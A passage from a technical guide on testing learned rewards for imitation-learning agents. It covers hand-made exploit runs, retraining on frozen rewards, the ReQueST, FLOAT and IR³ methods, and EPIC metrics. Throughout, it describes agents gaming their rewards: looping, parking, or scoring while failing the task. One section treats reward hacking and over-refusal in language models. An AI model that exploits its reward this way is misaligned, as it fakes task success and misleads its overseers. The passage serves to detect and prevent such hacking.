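3. **Looped:** movement back and forth that never finishes the task.
4. **Cut short:** an episode that ends before the task is complete.
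5. **Parked:** the expert's average position throughout.
6. **Without the object:** the expert's movements with an empty hand.

Each of these can score well because of a weakness described earlier, such as a positive reward at every step or a transport plan that ignores order.

In the earlier block task, a hand carries a block 1 metre in five frames. With equal weights on the hand and the block, plain transport gives these costs:

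| Run | Positions of hand and block (m) | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable copy | 5 cm behind the expert throughout | 0.1 |
| Reversed | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0 |
| Looped | 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.2 |
| Stalled | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cut short | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without the object | Hand as in the demonstration, block at 0 | 0.5 |
| Parked | 0.5 throughout | 0.6 |

If a bad run's learned return is within a margin m of the expert's, the exploitable slack at that margin is at least the difference between their true returns. The looped run leaves the block where it started, so it loses the whole value of the task, and the slack at margin 0.2 is at least that large.

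This lower bound holds only if a permitted policy could produce the bad run. The reversed run starts with the block at the far end, which can't happen in this task, so its perfect score is a warning that the reward ignores order, but it doesn't measure slack. In the drawer task, a robot can open the drawer and shut it again, so that run gives a bound at margin zero.

Edited recordings can make a reward look safer than it is. A reversed recording pairs each state with an action that doesn't lead to the next one, so if the reward depends on actions, a discriminator may reject the run for that reason alone. It may also reject an edited image because erasing an object can leave visible traces. A person or a script should therefore perform the bad runs where possible. Stalled and looped runs should last as long as the episode allows, because under a positive reward their total may exceed the expert's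 only after many steps.

### What vision-language rewards accept

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on rewards from vision-language models, which compare images with text. The reward was the cosine similarity between the features of an agent's behaviour and those of a written instruction. The researchers fine-tuned the models on expert play in three games, then altered matching pairs of behaviour and instruction so that they no longer matched. They reversed some runs, swapped the order of two tasks, removed one of two tasks, and added "do not" to instructions. The models still gave the altered pairs high scores.

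The fine-tuning data had already included similar altered pairs as negative examples, so adding bad runs to the training data was not a complete remedy. A designer who tries it should keep some kinds of bad run out of training and use them in the test. Otherwise, the model may pass only because it has memorised the bad runs.

These errors also affected training. Adding a vision-language reward based on single frames to the game's own reward lowered agents' scores from 24.9 to 12.4 in the navigation game Minigrid and from 16.8 to 9.4 in the survival game Crafter. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

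To isolate the cause, Huang and colleagues replaced the model with simulated rewards computed from the internal state of Montezuma's Revenge. All agents also received a bonus for exploring:

| Added reward | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Correct subgoals, in order | 100% |
| Small extra rewards near each subgoal | 73.3% |
| Subgoals in any order | 16.7% |

In another comparison, removing some correct rewards did less harm than adding false rewards. The researchers acknowledge that their long tasks with sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm from false rewards.

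Their remedy gives a single reward when the similarity passes a threshold set from known successes, and reduces that reward for instructions that pass the threshold too often. For the single-frame model, this raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 and the Montezuma score by 14%, but lowered the Crafter score from 9.4 to 8.0. They tested models built on CLIP, which dates from 2021, so newer models may make fewer of these errors.

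High accuracy on a test set is weak evidence that a learned reward will train agents well. In Crafter, 98% of the validation examples that one model accepted were correct, yet agents trained on its reward did badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar behaviour during training, but it can also happen because successes are rare. Suppose a model accepts 97% of successes and 2% of failures. If half the test clips are successes, 98% of the clips it accepts are real successes. If an untrained agent succeeds in one clip out of 1,000, only about 5% of the accepted clips are real successes.

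### Train new agents on a frozen reward

Hand-made runs cover only the exploits the designer has thought of, but training can find others. The designer freezes a copy of the reward, trains several new policies on it from different random seeds, and checks whether the policies with a high return under the learned reward also succeed at the task.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used this method on rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training the original agent for longer while the reward was being learned improved that agent but made the frozen reward worse for training new ones. The researchers suspect that the comparisons came to include mostly good running, so the reward model learned little about the poor behaviour that a new agent starts with. Demonstrations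 are also mostly good behaviour, so rewards learned from them may have the same weakness.

Their smaller test had two rooms joined by a doorway, with a true reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely entered the outer room, so the data hardly constrained the learned reward there. When new agents trained on a single reward model, some did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five reward models removed these failures but made little difference to the original agents, so testing only the original agents would have missed the problem.

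Training one new agent on the learned reward is not enough to test it for exploits, because an exploit may appear in only some training runs. If an exploit appears in 30% of runs, the chance of seeing it in none of them is 17% with five seeds and 3% with ten.

A test should also train a policy for longer than the final policy will be trained, to show how much extra training the reward can withstand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on rewards that had been corrected using human feedback. The policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance in glucose monitoring deteriorated when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, which is sensible for the final policy.

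A retrained reward can fail this test even if the original agent learned the task well. McKinney and colleagues note that a designer who needs only the original policy in the original environment can keep that policy and discard the reward.

An agent can also succeed in the training environment with a faulty reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks C above B. The agent goes to A under either ranking, but if A becomes unreachable, an agent following the learned reward goes to C, the user's least preferred option. The designer should therefore repeat the test with the usual solution blocked or the objects moved.

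*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found a similar fault in a simple grid world. The learned reward closely matched the true one in the training environment, but in a changed environment it would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal. In another changed environment, the learned reward was distorted but still produced a good policy, so wrong reward values alone don't prove that an agent will fail.

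If a simulator can detect success, the designer can search for exploits more directly by training an agent on the frozen reward with a large penalty subtracted from every successful run. The agent then learns to find the failure that the learned reward scores highest. If that failure's return under the learned reward is within the margin of the expert's, the slack is at least the gap between their true returns.

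### Ask people about the highest-scoring behaviour

Without an automatic check for success, people have to judge the behaviour. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generate behaviour for them to judge, so the agent doesn't have to perform it. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. Record random behaviour and train a model to predict how the environment responds to actions.
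2. Use this model to generate four kinds of hypothetical behaviour: the kind with the highest predicted reward, the kind with the lowest, the kind on which several reward models disagree most, and the kind least like anything already labelled.
3. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain the reward models on the new labels, and repeat until the person is satisfied with the results.

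The search maximises J(τ) + λ · log p(τ), where τ is the hypothetical run, J measures one of the four properties, and p is the run's probability under the environment model. A larger λ makes the run more realistic but may exclude unusual exploits.

The researchers tested the method on a two-dimensional navigation task with a goal and a trap. They first trained the reward models on a few labelled demonstrations, which showed neutral states on the way to the goal and good states inside it. The models wrongly predicted that states further up and to the right, past the goal, were also good. The first reward-maximising queries were therefore in the upper-right corner. After the simulated user labelled them neutral, later queries clustered inside the goal.

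The *false-positive rate* was the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classified as good. ReQueST made such mistakes rare, and did significantly better than two methods that collected feedback only on states an agent had visited in the training environment. ReQueST also detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

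The test conditions favoured ReQueST. The users were simulated and always gave correct labels. Training started far from the trap and testing started near it, so the other methods had little chance to learn about it. When training and testing started from the same point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes did worse. Removing only the reward-maximising queries didn't reduce the reward model's accuracy on this task, so those queries alone can't explain the improvement.

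Generated behaviour must also make sense to the person judging it. In a car-racing game with camera images, ReQueST produced incomprehensible runs when its search was unconstrained, and it worked best when every run had to follow the environment model. For a robot, the designer can have people watch the highest-scoring simulated runs. If they find a bad run and the reward comes from a distance formula, the designer should change the ground cost, because there is no reward model to retrain.

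### Track success alongside learned return

During the main training run, the designer should regularly save the policy and test it on an independent measure of success, such as a sensor that the reward doesn't use or a person's judgement of randomly chosen videos. If the reward is retrained during the run, the designer should also score every saved policy with one fixed copy of the reward, since returns from different versions of the discriminator are not comparable.

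Suppose the designer tests each saved policy on 50 rollouts:

| Training steps | Learned return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 | 30% |
| 200,000 | 60 | 62% |
| 300,000 | 72 | 78% |
| 400,000 | 80 | 70% |
| 500,000 | 88 | 46% |

The learned return rises throughout, while success peaks at 300,000 steps. The fall from 78% to 70% by 400,000 steps could easily be chance, because the difference between two measurements has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. By 500,000 steps the fall is 32 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. With 400 rollouts per policy, the standard error would have been about 3 points, so the designer could have seen the problem at 400,000 steps.

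The timing of rewards can show the problem sooner. Huang and colleagues counted the steps between each reward and when the agent actually reached the goal. Many rewards arrived too early, which points to false positives, while others arrived too late or not at all.

### How many rollouts are enough

A policy that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

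p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If none of 50 rollouts fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 5.8%. A single failure raises the limit to 9.1%. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 rollouts without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

The formula applies only to the policy tested, in the conditions tested. It does not cover a policy trained from another seed or a table height absent from the test. It also fails if the designer uses the same rollouts to choose the policy. A policy with a 6% failure rate has about a 4.5% chance of completing 50 rollouts without a failure, so if a designer tests 20 such policies, there is a 60% chance that at least one has a perfect record. The designer should therefore choose a policy with one set of rollouts and measure its failure rate with a new set.

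### Automatic alarms on robots

On real robots, someone has to notice each failure. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, automated part of this work with a detector called FLOAT, which uses a transport distance as an alarm instead of a reward:

1. Convert the camera images from the current run and from every demonstration into features, using the policy's own image encoder.
2. Compute the transport cost between the current run and each demonstration, and keep the lowest.
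3. Raise an alarm if this cost exceeds a threshold set from successful runs, such as their 95th percentile.

The paper calls the ground cost cosine similarity, but an implementer needs cosine distance, since minimising similarity would favour the worst matches.

Across four tasks on a real robot arm, FLOAT's average accuracy was nearly 95%, more than 20 percentage points higher than the best earlier detector. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed runs in which the detector raised an alarm and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm. In a separate comparison on two of the tasks, FLOAT, which matches the whole run to the demonstrations, reached about 95% for pouring marbles and 80% for hanging a mug. A simpler detector, which compared only the current image with its nearest neighbours in the demonstrations, reached 65% and 52%.

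As the policy improves and fails less often, a larger share of alarms are false. In the mug task, FLOAT detected 78% of failures and raised false alarms in about 18% of successful runs. At those rates, if the policy fails in 10 runs out of 100, FLOAT would raise about 8 correct alarms and 16 false ones. Some false alarms came from slow runs that eventually succeeded. FLOAT was also slow to detect some early failures, so a person may arrive after the robot has dropped the mug.

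Yu and colleagues tested FLOAT on cloned policies, which have no reward to exploit. An agent trained on a transport reward is a harder case, because it has learned to reduce a distance very similar to the one FLOAT measures. The alarm should therefore use different features from the reward, just as a limit on the policy should. The designer should also check a random sample of the runs that raise no alarm.

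### Reconstruct the reward from behaviour

Sometimes an auditor has the trained model but not the reward that shaped it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct such a reward for language models by comparing a model's responses before and after training:

1. For each prompt, collect one response from the trained model and four from the original.
2. Train a reward model to pick out the trained model's response. Under the paper's assumptions, its score reflects how much more likely training made that response.
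3. Split the score into contributions from many features, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents each response with a small number of active features.
4. Compare each feature's contribution on known examples of reward hacking with its usual contribution, and flag the features that are unusually high.

Step 4 flags a feature if it adds to the reward on the hacked examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. Suppose a feature for padded lists normally contributes 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and contributes 0.9 on hacked responses. That is three standard deviations above normal, so the method flags it. The method does not flag a helpfulness feature that rises from 2.0 to 2.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, even though it contributes more reward.

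When the original reward was known, the reconstructed rewards ranked responses similarly to it, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 across five reward models. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards were almost as good as the originals, winning 46% to 49% of direct comparisons.

The flagged features also helped detect hacked responses. Given one hacked and one clean response, their combined contribution was higher for the hacked one 86% to 91% of the time. Accuracy was 68% to 72% with the original reward and 58% to 79% with simple rules such as response length. According to the abstract, precision was above 90%, but the detailed results don't include precision at any threshold. The closest measure they include is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 0.78 to 0.84.

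Penalising the flagged features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly.

IR³ needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is better at measuring a known exploit than at finding a new one. The reconstructed reward alone can't identify new exploits, because it reflects everything that training changed, including real improvements. A designer who already has the learned reward can skip the reconstruction and look for features that are unusually high in bad runs trained on that reward, though Beigi and colleagues tested IR³ only on language models.

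### Why reward-comparison metrics seldom apply

Some researchers compare reward functions directly, without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues introduced the best-known metric of this kind, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It is meant to ignore differences that never affect which policy is best, such as scale and reward shaping. EPIC first replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

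where s′ is the next state, and S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random. Shaping changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so it cancels out. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1.

EPIC can detect faults that training in one environment would miss. For example, the distance between the two rewards in the earlier two-door house example is above zero, provided the chosen transitions include some that are impossible in the original house.

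The metric has three requirements that imitation projects seldom meet:

- **A second reward.** To measure error, this must be the true reward or something close to it. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks.
- **A reward for each separate transition.** Many transport rewards depend on the rest of the run, so they give no fixed value to a single step.
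- **Good coverage.** The chosen transitions must include those that the optimal policies visit. Otherwise EPIC can miss an error in exactly the place where training would find it.

Even a small EPIC distance may guarantee little. The paper proves that the loss of true return between optimal policies is at most

16K · ‖R‖ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K measures how poorly the chosen transitions cover those the policies visit. With γ = 0.99, ‖R‖ = 1 and the best possible K of 1, keeping the loss below 2 points out of 100 requires a distance of at most 0.00125, or a correlation above 0.999997. A large distance doesn't prove that a reward is bad either, because in some environments every policy earns the same return.

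*STARC* (2023) generalises this approach into a family of metrics and compares many variants, including EPIC. These metrics also measure the difference between two given rewards, so testing a learned reward still requires a trustworthy one to compare it with.

When no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and looking for clusters, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. This works only if the methods make different mistakes, which is unlikely if they all use the same image features.

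### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and true returns both stay low | The agent has not learned the reward | Check scaling and exploration, then add smoothing |
| Episodes run to the time limit without success | The reward is always positive | Use fixed-length episodes |
| The agent ends episodes early | The reward is mostly negative | Use fixed-length episodes |
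| Steps in the wrong order score like the expert's | The reward ignores order | Switch to ORCA or a narrow time band |
| The agent stops at a subgoal | Many agent frames can match one expert frame | Limit the matches per expert frame |
| An empty hand scores well | The features or weights neglect the object | Add the object's measured position |
| The agent parks at the average position | Entropic regularisation is too strong | Reduce ε |
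| Near-misses score almost as well as successes | The reward is too smooth | Lower the temperature or allow a steeper slope |
| Unseen demonstrations score far below training ones | The discriminator has overfitted | Regularise it or add demonstrations |
| Scores change with lighting or background | The reward uses irrelevant features | Vary those features in the training images |
| Learned return rises while success falls | The agent has found an exploit | Stop training and inspect the highest-scoring failures |
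| The reward and the agent's behaviour swing back and forth | The discriminator forgets old exploits | Keep a store of past behaviour |
| New agents fail on a frozen discriminator | The reward suited only the original agent | Keep the original policy and discard the reward |
| The agent fails when objects move | The reward depends on the original layout | Record demonstrations in changed layouts |
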